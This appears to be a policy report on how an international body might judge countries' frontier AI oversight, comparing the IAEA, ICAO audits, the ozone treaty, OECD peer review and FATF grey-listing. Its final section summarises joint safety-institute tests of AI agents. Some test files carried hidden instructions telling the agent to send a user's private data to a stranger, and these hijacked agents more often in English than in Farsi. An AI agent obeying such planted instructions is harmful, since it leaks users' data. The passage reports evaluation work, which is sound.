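A body that judges frontier AI may need information that would be dangerous to spread. Its staff could learn a developer's algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings, and an intruder could copy whatever the body stored. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets. Developers and their home governments would expect states to use an AI body in the same way, and would resist letting its inspectors in.

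One proposal is to leave sensitive access to national regulators. American officials would inspect American developers, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, and each regulator would act as a "firewall" between the companies and the international organisation. The organisation's staff would judge the regulators without entering the laboratories.

Much of their work would not require secrets. Testers can find out whether a model gives instructions for terrorism without knowing how the developer trained it. Setting a threshold for training compute is harder, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same number of operations. But regulators could estimate that improvement without seeing the algorithms, by comparing models' training compute with their scores on standard tests.

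Trager and colleagues borrow procedures from the IAEA for handling information that is both secret and necessary. After the Persian Gulf War, the discovery of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq led the agency to consider intelligence from national governments. Only a few staff saw it, under non-disclosure agreements, and the agency punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director general in private. Research by Austin Carson and Allison Carnegie, a co-author of the proposal, suggests that these precautions led governments to share more. A government could instead recommend an AI standard without explaining its technical basis, but other countries would then have less reason to adopt it.

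The firewall would greatly limit independent checking. A secretariat could confirm that the home regulator had the power to stop a release and employed enough engineers, but it could not easily confirm that the regulator had understood a dangerous test result. Auditors who asked only whether the United States had a capable aviation regulator would probably have approved the FAA, whose certifications other countries widely trusted. Yet the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding the danger of its flight-control software, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

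Scrutiny would also be weakest in the countries with the most capable models, where the risk is greatest. Those countries could keep international inspectors out, while small states that used the monitoring service would open their companies to them. Trager and colleagues mention that participating states could make direct inspection a condition of trade, but they expect this to be controversial and fear that it would make the certificate less valuable. A club of aligned countries might do better, because its members would trust each other with more access.

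A possible compromise is for the secretariat to choose a few of the regulator's past decisions at random and re-examine the evidence for them on the regulator's premises, without taking any files away. Its staff would still learn some secrets, but they could check whether the regulator's reports matched the tests behind them.

### Aviation audits

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, already examines national regulators in roughly the way the proposal describes. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which began in 1999, sends teams of trained auditors, some of them on loan from national authorities. They look for eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. Five concern what the state has put in place:

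- aviation legislation
- detailed operating regulations
- a regulator with clear functions
- qualified technical staff
- guidance and tools for those staff

The other three concern what the regulator does with them:

- licensing and certification
- surveillance of the industry
- resolution of safety problems

ICAO can also issue mandatory information requests about particular parts of a state's system. If the auditors doubt that a state can properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air navigation services, they may raise a "significant safety concern". ICAO publishes unresolved concerns and scores showing how fully each state has implemented the eight elements, so passengers, insurers and other governments can see which countries fall short.

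ICAO leaves the consequences of non-compliance to governments, and the United States is not the only one to act on ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues report that some countries admit aircraft only from states that comply with the standards, and that China accepts foreign crew licences only if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. A government can also act before any audit. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner that took off there crashed in the Sinai desert.

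Auditors who find a serious problem can also arrange help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the concern. An AI secretariat could make refusals easier to accept by offering a similar route back to certification. However, staff who had helped a country pass would have an interest in declaring success.

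The audits' effect on air safety is hard to isolate. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is good evidence that flying became safer under ICAO's system, but weak evidence about the audits, because they began more than fifty years into the period and aircraft, engines and training were improving throughout.

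ICAO's audit method should transfer to AI more easily than its standards. Auditors could inspect an AI regulator's powers, staffing and follow-up much as ICAO inspects those of an aviation authority. But ICAO's auditors apply detailed rules that governments have refined over decades, and many countries have people with long experience of running airlines and airports. Governments have not yet agreed on what a competent frontier AI regulator should require, and many of the people who could advise them work for AI developers.

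### The ozone treaty's clause for outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The UN Environment Programme's *Decision XXIV/2* sets out an exception under Article 4(8), which lets members trade with an outsider if a meeting of the parties, rather than the importing state alone, determines that the outsider fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules. The outsider must also have submitted data showing this.

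*Decision IV/17C* (1992), recorded in the environmental law database ECOLEX, sets out the procedure the parties worked out. A country outside the treaty had until 31 March 1993 to notify the secretariat that it complied and to send supporting data. A country that did so could receive a provisional exemption from some of the trade controls until the next meeting of the parties. The secretariat passed the data to all the parties and to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten that handles most compliance questions. The committee could comment, but the parties made the final decision.

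They made at least seven decisions under the clause between 1992 and 2012, though some set general rules and did not judge a named country. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a 1992 decision that applied the clause to Colombia, the general procedure from the same year, and further decisions from 1993, 1994, 2003 and 2005. In 2012 the parties applied the clause to Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua.

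The 2012 cases were easier than most AI cases would be, because all seven countries already belonged to the Protocol and only had to join its Beijing Amendment, which added further controls. The clause let them keep trading while they ratified the amendment. An AI club could use a similar provision for countries that had adopted its rules but not yet formally joined.

The clause is less helpful for a country whose rules are different. It requires "full compliance" with the treaty's own limits, and the parties can compare a country's reported production and consumption of each chemical with those limits. A club could borrow that approach for simple duties, such as reporting incidents within a fixed time. But it could not use such a comparison to judge whether one country's liability law controls risk as well as another's licensing system.

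National law can make the collective verdict binding at the border. The New Zealand government's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000* (2000) define a "complying country" as one found in full compliance in accordance with the Protocol, so New Zealand needs no separate procedure. If members of an AI club wrote their import rules in this way, none of them could quietly relax the standard for a favoured trading partner. But a member that distrusted a verdict would have to change its law or break with the club, unless it had kept the power to reject it.

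Governments take the final decision in both precedents, so neither secretariat has as much power as the AI proposal might give one. Under that proposal, losing a certificate could close every participating market at once. Governments would probably insist on a vote before that happened, as the ozone treaty's parties did, and the vote would bring back some of the political influence that an independent staff is meant to prevent.

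### The call for an international institution

Interest in an international AI body grew in September 2026. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the President of Finland published on 21 September, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

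Such an institution could write a club's standard and gather facts. But the Call does not mention certifying countries or restricting trade, and "verification" could mean checking companies, governments or both. Convening states when a model reaches some dangerous level of ability is also a weaker power than giving a verdict, because governments would still decide what to do.

Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at first. The countries included Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day there were 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The signatories therefore came from many regions but did not include the United States and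 China, which have most of the leading developers.

The United States and China have different reasons for caution. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China's position is compatible with a UN institution, but not necessarily with a club of like-minded countries that would judge China's laws from outside.

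The main follow-up was the Paris Declaration of 9 November, which cites the Call. Its signatories include France, Japan and Britain, none of which had signed the Call at its launch, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The text published by Government.nl creates no institution. It commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities, so each state can decide whose standards to recognise. The signatories promised only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the document lacked teeth.

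Three days later Britain and Norway agreed to strengthen their dialogue on making international AI governance "more complementary and interoperable". The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, but it connects one of the Call's leading sponsors with a country that had stayed out. Stanciuc reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

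Governments can move quickly when the leading power wants an institution. In 1944, 52 of them negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month, after an invitation from President Roosevelt. An AI secretariat without the United States could still begin with willing countries, as Trager and colleagues suggest. It could audit its members' regulators and develop a common method, but it would have little to offer the United States in return for access to American regulators' evidence.

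## How does peer review reach a verdict, and what if penalties follow?

Governments that would not let an international staff judge them may still agree to peer review, in which they judge one another. In *Peer Review*, an OECD paper, Pagani described the method's ultimate goal as helping the reviewed state make better policy, adopt good practices and comply with agreed standards. A comparability finding has a different purpose, because market access depends on it. The campaign against money laundering is the best example of what happens when governments attach penalties to a method designed for giving advice.

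### Review by equals

The OECD has used peer review since its founding in 1961, and its members take turns reviewing each other. In an early description of the method, the OECD wrote that "today's reviewers will be in the hot seat themselves tomorrow" and argued that no country feels singled out if all of them go through the same exercise. To belong to the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of foreign aid donors, a country must undergo regular reviews and serve as a reviewer of other members.

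The committee's staff look for examiners whose aid programmes resemble the one under review in size and complexity, and also consider language and geography. In a note on the procedure, the OECD describes the examiners, the staff and the reviewed country as working "in a spirit of team collaboration". That suits a review whose worst outcome is an embarrassing report, but collaboration would be harder to sustain if companies in the examining countries stood to gain from an unfavourable one.

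### The Working Group on Bribery

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires its parties to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. All the parties belong to the Working Group on Bribery, which checks whether each has done so. According to the OECD's published procedures (2024), Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, has called this the "gold standard" of monitoring. Reviews are compulsory and aim to establish the "functional equivalence" of the parties' efforts, so a country may use different legal means if they have the same effect. Whoever judges whether AI safety regimes are comparable would be looking for much the same thing.

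The group has examined countries in phases, starting with their legal texts and then moving on to the institutions that enforce them and how they apply the law. Later phases concentrate on enforcement results and on recommendations the country has not carried out. These phases roughly match the three layers of evidence about an AI regime, except that "results" here mostly means investigations and prosecutions, because nobody can count undetected bribes.

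A review proceeds as follows:

1. The group picks two countries as lead examiners, after consulting the country under review, and those two choose the experts.
2. The reviewed country answers a standard questionnaire, plus extra questions about its own system.
3. The OECD invites companies and civil society groups to send in written evidence.
4. The examiners and OECD staff visit for two to four days and talk to officials such as prosecutors, police and tax inspectors. They also meet people from outside government.
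5. The examiners and staff draft a report with recommendations, and the country comments on it.
6. The full group debates the draft. The reviewed country can bring its own enforcement officials to answer questions.
7. The group adopts the report and publishes it.
8. The country reports back in writing within 24 months on what it has done.

The group adopts these reports by "consensus minus one". The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page explains that this means a country under evaluation cannot veto the findings and can only insist that the report fully reflect its views. This protection matters because under ordinary consensus any government could block criticism of itself.

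But the rule removes only the reviewed state's veto. Read literally, it lets any other member hold up a report, so a state with one loyal ally might still get the text softened. A large group can pressure a lone objector, but an AI club might have only a few members, several of them close allies, so it would do better to adopt reports by a large majority.

During the visit, the reviewed country does not have to disclose information that its own laws protect. This limit would matter more for AI than it does for bribery. In a bribery review it might cover an open criminal investigation, while in an AI review it could cover developers' trade secrets and classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which may be the best evidence of whether the regulator is doing its job.

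### From advice to pressure

*Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, a study of the Working Group, observes that such reviews usually cannot punish states that ignore the recommendations, and that political will is crucial. The group can still put pressure on a country that keeps failing to implement the convention. It can demand more frequent reports, write to the responsible minister, summon the country's ambassador to a meeting or send a delegation of senior officials. It can also publish a statement of concern, or publicly refuse to let the country move on to the next phase of monitoring.

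The strongest measure is a due diligence warning. After warning the government confidentially, the group can announce that the country's poor implementation may justify extra checks on companies based there. In March 2023 the group adopted a reference document on the procedure. The announcement would shift some of the consequences from the government to its exporters, though foreign banks and customers would decide how to react. An AI club could issue a similar warning about models from a poorly regulated country before restricting them.

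The group also separates being a reviewer from being under review. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the OECD's governing council suspended Russia from all of the Working Group's activities except monitoring, so the group could still examine Russia's record.

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which has more than 170 members, uses peer review to examine whether a country can obtain information about bank accounts and company owners, and whether it passes that information to other governments on request. Reviewers rate the country on ten elements and give it an overall grade of compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The Forum imposes no penalty, but the European Union considers the grade when it draws up its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. Officials who award a "partially compliant"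 grade therefore know that it may have consequences elsewhere.

### How FATF rates a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has gone furthest in attaching penalties to peer review. The G7 created it in 1989 with 16 members to combat the laundering of drug money (Zerden 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*), and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. It has no founding treaty and only about 65 staff. It had 39 members when Zerden wrote, but nine regional bodies have extended its standards to more than 200 jurisdictions.

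FATF gives each country two sets of ratings:

| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **What the assessors rate** | 40 recommendations | 11 "immediate outcomes" |
| **What they want to know** | Whether the required laws, powers and institutions exist | Whether the system works in practice |
| **Example** | The law makes terrorist financing a crime | The authorities investigate and prosecute terrorist financing |
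| **Ratings, best to worst** | Compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant | High, substantial, moderate, low |

FATF added effectiveness ratings to its method in 2013 because a country could have excellent statutes that nobody enforced. Effectiveness is harder to rate than the statutes themselves. Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book on FATF, said in a talk that it was among the first international organisations to try to measure how well laws work, and that people still disagree about what an effective law looks like. Assessors of AI regimes would face the same difficulty. They could easily establish whether a country requires developers to test their models, but they would need a shared idea of good testing to rate the results.

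A team of experts from other governments and international organisations carries out each evaluation. It reviews the laws first and uses its findings to decide what to focus on during a visit. It then writes a draft with a proposed rating for every recommendation and outcome.

The country can contest those ratings before they become final by commenting on the draft in writing, supplying further evidence and meeting the assessors. Reviewers from outside the team also check whether the ratings fit the evidence and match the treatment of other countries. The most important disagreements go to a working group and then to the plenary of all members, which can change a rating only with broad agreement. Once the report is final, the main way for a country to get a better rating is to fix the problem and ask for a new assessment.

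These exchanges catch mistakes and give the country something like a fair hearing, but they also give it several chances to bargain. The other governments taking part will face evaluations too, so a strict reading of the standard now could count against them later.

### Onto the grey list and off it

A country with bad enough ratings enters a separate process under FATF's International Co-operation Review Group. The group identifies countries with strategic deficiencies and works with them, according to FATF (2022). In the previous round of evaluations, a country qualified for this process if, for example, it had low or moderate ratings on at least nine of the eleven outcomes and at least two of those were low. It then normally had about a year to improve before FATF decided whether to list it.

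If serious gaps remain, the government makes a high-level political commitment to an action plan, and FATF puts the country on its grey list, officially the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". FATF puts countries it considers high-risk on its black list and asks other governments to take action over them. It has asked for full countermeasures, such as restrictions on financial dealings, only against Iran and North Korea. FATF updates both lists three times a year.

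To leave the grey list, a country must complete its action plan. FATF then sends a team to confirm that the reforms are real and likely to last. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quotes the condition that the country show "the necessary political commitment and institutional capacity to sustain implementation".

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks impose the penalty for grey-listing, which does not itself restrict any transaction. Regulators fine banks heavily for failing to screen risky customers, and Standard Chartered alone had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore use FATF's list to identify risky countries. They may then delay payments to a listed country, charge more for them or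 stop doing business there. This hurts local banks, which press their government to pass the laws that FATF wants.

This arrangement also shields FATF from complaints. Zerden notes, following Morse, that a listed government cannot lobby FATF to stop the banks, because the banks act on their own. An AI club could not count on similar help from companies, because a company that buys access to a foreign AI model usually faces no fine for failing to ask how well the developer's government supervises it. Unless the club's members created such a liability, they would have to close their markets themselves and accept responsibility for doing so.

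### Do countries change their laws to get off the list?

In the talk, Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing. In 2009, the year before FATF began publishing its current type of list, about 20 percent of the countries it never listed had such a law, and none of those it later listed did. After sixty months, an unlisted country had roughly a 25 percent chance of having adopted a strong law, while almost every listed country had done so. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, moved more slowly than many listed countries.

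A general rise in concern about terrorism after 2001 does not easily explain the reversal, because it should have affected both groups. But FATF lists countries because their rules are weak, and it tells them which laws to pass to get off the list. The comparison therefore shows that governments do what FATF asks when they have a strong reason to. It is weaker evidence of whether they enforce the new laws, which costs more and is harder for outsiders to check.

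### How much does listing cost?

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure the penalty. They collected quarterly data on 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, from 2000 to 2017. Because of gaps in the data, the main estimates cover 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Many other factors affect capital inflows, from American interest rates to a country's own credit rating, so they used machine learning to choose the most relevant of 2,842 control variables.

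They found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP on average around the time of grey-listing, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 percent of GDP. These are shares of quarterly GDP, and in a simpler analysis in the same paper, inflows recovered after the initial drop. The result therefore does not mean that a listed country loses 7.6 percent of its annual output every year.

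The size of the effect is uncertain because periods around a grey-listing made up only about 0.7 percent of the observations, and because the estimate ranged from 4.8 to 8.2 percent depending on how many quarters were counted before and after the announcement.

A newer study, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Inter-American Development Bank, 2026), estimated a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. The study tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation, so its estimate leaves out part of the total cost. It also found that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost flows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

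Other results are mixed. Kida and Paetzold describe a study of payment messages between banks that found grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, but also several studies that found little or no effect. Morse estimated that cross-border bank lending to listed countries fell by around 15 percent. That estimate rested on ten listed countries, and the effect nearly disappears in a sample that includes all 47 that FATF listed during the period. Banks also have other sources of information, including companies that sell risk profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little from a country's listing.

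The threat could still work even if the actual losses are small, because a finance minister who expects foreign banks to leave has a good reason to change the law. An AI club's penalty would be clearer, since a company would know whether it had lost easier access to a market. But the finding about slow recovery probably applies to AI as well, because business customers who had rebuilt their software around another developer's model would not all switch back as soon as the original supplier's government passed its review.

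### Good paperwork and dirty money

Governments comply with FATF's recommendations much more fully on paper than in practice. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that FATF rates 96 percent of states compliant or largely compliant with its requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet a leak from HSBC's Swiss business revealed that its bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers exposed banks and law firms that had routinely broken the rules. Researchers who posed as suspicious customers found that banks often failed to screen them properly, and that wealthy countries were among the worst performers.

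These cases show how misleading the ratings for laws would be by themselves. They do not prove that the ratings are wrong, because a country can deserve a high rating for its laws and a low one for outcomes. FATF introduced the second set of ratings to show that difference.

Nobody has shown that FATF's lists reduce money laundering. Zerden points out that Morse's book does not test this, as Morse acknowledges. Lagarda and Verastegui say their own results do not test it either. Launderers hide what they do, so there is no reliable total to compare before and after. Terrorist attacks are easier to count. Morse said that countries suffered fewer and less serious attacks after adopting comprehensive laws on terrorist financing, but added that governments worried about terrorism may have been taking many other measures at the same time.

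### Who ends up on the list?

Critics also accuse FATF of favouring powerful countries. *Greylisted and Red Flags*, by the consultancy Insight Threat Intelligence, counted only three places from the Global North on the two lists at the time: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. The Geneva paper argued in 2019 that member governments were politicising a process that should be technical. Most countries that must follow the standards are not full members of FATF, and Morse described the system as very unequal. Morse gave the example of Fiji, which might reasonably ask why it needs elaborate laws against a kind of crime it hardly has.

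Differences in capacity could also explain the pattern, because poorer countries have fewer trained regulators and an honest assessment would put more of them on the list. Having powerful allies also does not always keep a country off it. Zerden reports Morse's finding that at least eighteen official US allies had appeared on the grey list, and praises FATF for listing both Turkey, a NATO member, and the United Arab Emirates despite reforms in both countries.

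The claim that FATF treats the largest financial centres like small ones is harder to argue. FATF has never grey-listed the United States, although Morse mentioned that American laws on trusts and real estate had let people hide money there. A large financial centre with good laws may also handle more dirty money than a small one with bad laws, so ratings of how well a country controls its risk don't show how much risk it creates for everyone else. The same would be true of AI, where a modest weakness in American supervision could endanger more people than having no rules at all in a country without a frontier developer.

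Listing can hurt people who have nothing to do with crime. According to Morse, some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, which can charge more, and for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. FATF's lists were only one of several causes. FATF has responded by urging banks to judge each customer's risk instead of cutting off whole countries. But it cannot make them do so, because its influence depends on banks making their own decisions.

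### FATF's new round

FATF has accepted parts of this criticism. Its review of past evaluations found many systems ineffective. According to JD Supra, the problems included investigating and prosecuting money laundering and finding out who really owns companies. FATF therefore promised to give major risks more attention and focus follow-up on results in the current round, which began in 2024. It has also shortened the evaluation cycle. Assessors now give each country a set of priority actions, and FATF later checks whether it has completed them.

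FATF also changed its rules on which countries to consider for listing. Since October 2024 it has given priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors. It does not normally consider the least developed countries unless its members agree that one of them poses a significant risk, and it gives such a country longer to improve. FATF amended the procedures again in December 2025, according to PwC Plus.

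The change should reduce the number of poor countries on the grey list. It is also sensible because reviewing countries with little money to launder took time that FATF could have spent on larger financial centres. An AI club could likewise start with countries that host frontier developers or very large data centres, and leave the rest until their companies want to export advanced models. That would spare small regulators a lot of work, but the club would have to review the most powerful governments first.

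### What the OECD does on AI

The OECD has not applied its peer review method to AI safety regimes. Its main work on advanced AI developers is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 launched that process in 2023, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct. Under the framework, developers answer standard questions about how they carry out the code's 11 actions, including how they assess risks and report incidents. The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

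On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework, mainly to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized companies. It is still voluntary. Companies describe their own practices, and no team of foreign officials visits them or rates their governments. The OECD has begun to analyse the new submissions, including what they show about how AI agents are governed, and has compared the framework with the EU's AI rules.

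That work could help an adjudicator. If every large developer in a country gave vague answers about testing, examiners would know what to ask that country's regulator. The comparison with EU rules is also a small step towards a common vocabulary. But a company's account of its own practices can't show whether anyone in government checks them.

The OECD's AI Index assesses countries' progress in implementing the OECD Recommendation on AI, a set of broad, non-binding principles that cover AI in general. A country could implement these principles well and still have no power to stop the release of a dangerous frontier model.

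### Could peers judge frontier AI oversight?

Peer review needs examiners who know the work. The Working Group on Bribery can choose its two lead examiners from dozens of countries that prosecute corruption. An AI club would have far fewer to choose from, because few governments require evaluations of frontier models. The United States and China have the most direct experience with frontier developers, but each would have reason to distrust the other as an examiner. For its first few years, the club might have to send the same few officials to every review.

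FATF's early history suggests that a club need not wait until all its members have good systems. Fewer than ten countries had laws against terrorist financing in 2001, but governments still agreed on a standard and began to measure themselves against it. FATF also relied on peer pressure for its first decade and did not publish a list of offending countries until 2000. Governments regulating AI could start the same way, with reviews of one another that did not affect trade. They would learn how to examine a regulator before a mistake could shut anyone out of a market, although frontier AI is changing too fast for them to take ten years over it.

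Capable examiners may be harder to find than willing countries. A FATF assessor can ask a bank supervisor how many inspections it carried out and what it did about the failures. An AI examiner would have to judge whether the regulator understood a test that seemed to show a model helping with a biological weapon, and whether the developer responded adequately. The tests are still immature, and the OECD has published a roadmap for closing the "AI evaluation gap". Examiners could hardly grade regulators on methods that specialists have not settled. A visit of two to four days would be enough to interview officials, but probably not to repeat any of their work.

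Examiners could also have conflicts of interest, because most officials who understand frontier models work for governments whose countries have AI companies or want to attract them. They might learn valuable secrets during a review, and a harsh report could help their own country's industry. Bribery examiners rarely have so much to gain. An AI club could exclude examiners from countries with a direct competitor, but it would then lose some of the best qualified people.

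Penalties may harm candour most. An official who admits in an ordinary OECD review that the regulator is short of engineers might get a useful recommendation, which could help the regulator win a larger budget. If market access depends on the report, the same admission might cost the country's developers billions of dollars, and lawyers would check every answer before the ministry sent it. Governments already hire consultants to prepare for FATF evaluations.

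OECD members can be frank partly because they take turns reviewing one another. Members of an AI club would judge outsiders who had no right to judge them back. They could be harsh with those outsiders but would still have reason to be gentle with one another if they also reviewed fellow members. To guard against this, the club could put its own members through the same evaluation, with the same published ratings, before it refused anyone else.

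A club could also reward honesty. It might let a country that disclosed a weakness when answering questions keep its access while it carried out an agreed plan, and suspend access if examiners found a serious weakness that the country had hidden. FATF already uses its grey list to give governments some credit for admitting deficiencies and committing to fix them. An AI club would have to be confident that its examiners could find weaknesses that a government hid.

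## Do AI safety institutes have the expertise to be the judge?

Many of the officials best able to examine a frontier AI regulator already work for AI safety institutes. They have run advanced models, tried to get past the models' safeguards and argued about what the scores mean. They also meet in the Network, whose members have tested models together three times. But no institute has yet had to judge a foreign government's rules and how it enforces them.

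### What the Network does

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024, without China. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the Network's purpose as building shared scientific understanding and recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do, and does not mention judging governments.

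Apart from the joint tests, members have mostly produced advice on how to test. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2026, records their agreement that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the result is. Members had not settled which findings to keep secret, or how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model.

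In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document. Several institutes published companion articles, including a French one on what to test first when time and money are short. The Network will focus next on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Three joint tests

The Network began with a pilot in November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three standard tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the American part used 14 languages and that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

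In February 2025 Singapore and Japan led a test of safeguards in ten languages. Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two published models. Another model scored the answers, and human annotators checked the scores. The model's scores differed from the annotators' more than 5 percent of the time in six languages, and 18.9 percent in Japanese. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the exercise, has a chapter on each language other than English. Kenya's institute wrote the one on Kiswahili, in which results for the two tested models differed by up to 31 percentage points.

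The July 2025 test, the largest, examined AI agents, which use tools such as email and web search to carry out tasks. Britain led a part on hacking, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

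The better agent passed about 46 percent of its tasks on average and the other about 23 percent. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, about 30 percent of innocent tasks ended because the agent could not carry them out.

An agent could also look safe because it is incompetent. Canadian analysts found that hidden instructions were less likely to hijack agents in Farsi than in English. They suspected that the agents could not follow the instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A regulator that saw only the scores might have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

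Two other models judged the agents' behaviour. Their judgements differed from those of human annotators on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In the hacking part, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The report's summary also contradicts its results on which of those two models performed worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers.

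Seah and colleagues explain that the exercise was meant to improve testing methods and that the scores were secondary. It was useful for that purpose, because the institutes found these problems and published them. But an adjudicator could not have closed a market on such evidence, because the fraud and leakage scores came from one run per model and language, and the report does not name the models.

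### Making test results comparable

Two institutes that test the same model may get different scores because their methods differ. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses this for automated tests, in which software, often another model, grades the answers. It separates producing a model's answers from scoring them. Under the guidance, scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders, and evaluators should check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

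How strictly evaluators should standardise prompts and settings depends on their purpose. They should hold a prompt constant to find out whether it works better on one model than another. To find the most each model can do, they should adapt the prompts to it, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do. The guidance recommends developing prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on a separate set, so that evaluators do not tune a model to the questions it is scored on.

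An adjudicator worried about terrorists would want to know the most a model can do, but test results also depend on the testers' skill. A strong team might get dangerous instructions out of a model that a weaker team reports as safe. If each institute tested its own country's models, the countries with the least skilled testers could appear to have the safest models. To avoid this, the same team would have to test models from several countries, or the institutes would have to exchange models and repeat one another's tests.

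Statistical uncertainty is easier to deal with. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian contribution to the Network's series, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On other questions of the same kind, it might score from 74 to 89 percent. Another model that scored 87 on the same test might be no better, so a club with a pass mark of 85 percent would pass one and fail the other without good reason.

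The guidance leaves out much of what an adjudicator would need, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model makes a person better at a harmful task, and the interpretation of results. The Network may take up these subjects later, but the methods are still unsettled. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, concluded from a workshop in April that many existing practices do not suit agents that act on their own over time.

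### Which members can run the tests?

Members contribute very different amounts to the joint work. Adan and colleagues went through the published reports on all three tests and recorded what each institute did:

| | Joint tests with a recorded role | Led all or part of a test | Ran models itself | People credited on the agent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| **United States** | 2 | 1 | 1 | Did not take part |
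| **European Union** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Canada** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Kenya** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last column is an estimate from the order of names on the report, and gives only a rough idea of how many people each institute could spare. Singapore, which is not in the table, led all three tests and ran models in each.

Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having its own computing resources. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test, which Singapore ran and scored with its own tools. Kenya therefore added risks to the test that the others might have missed, but the records don't show that it could have repeated the test alone.

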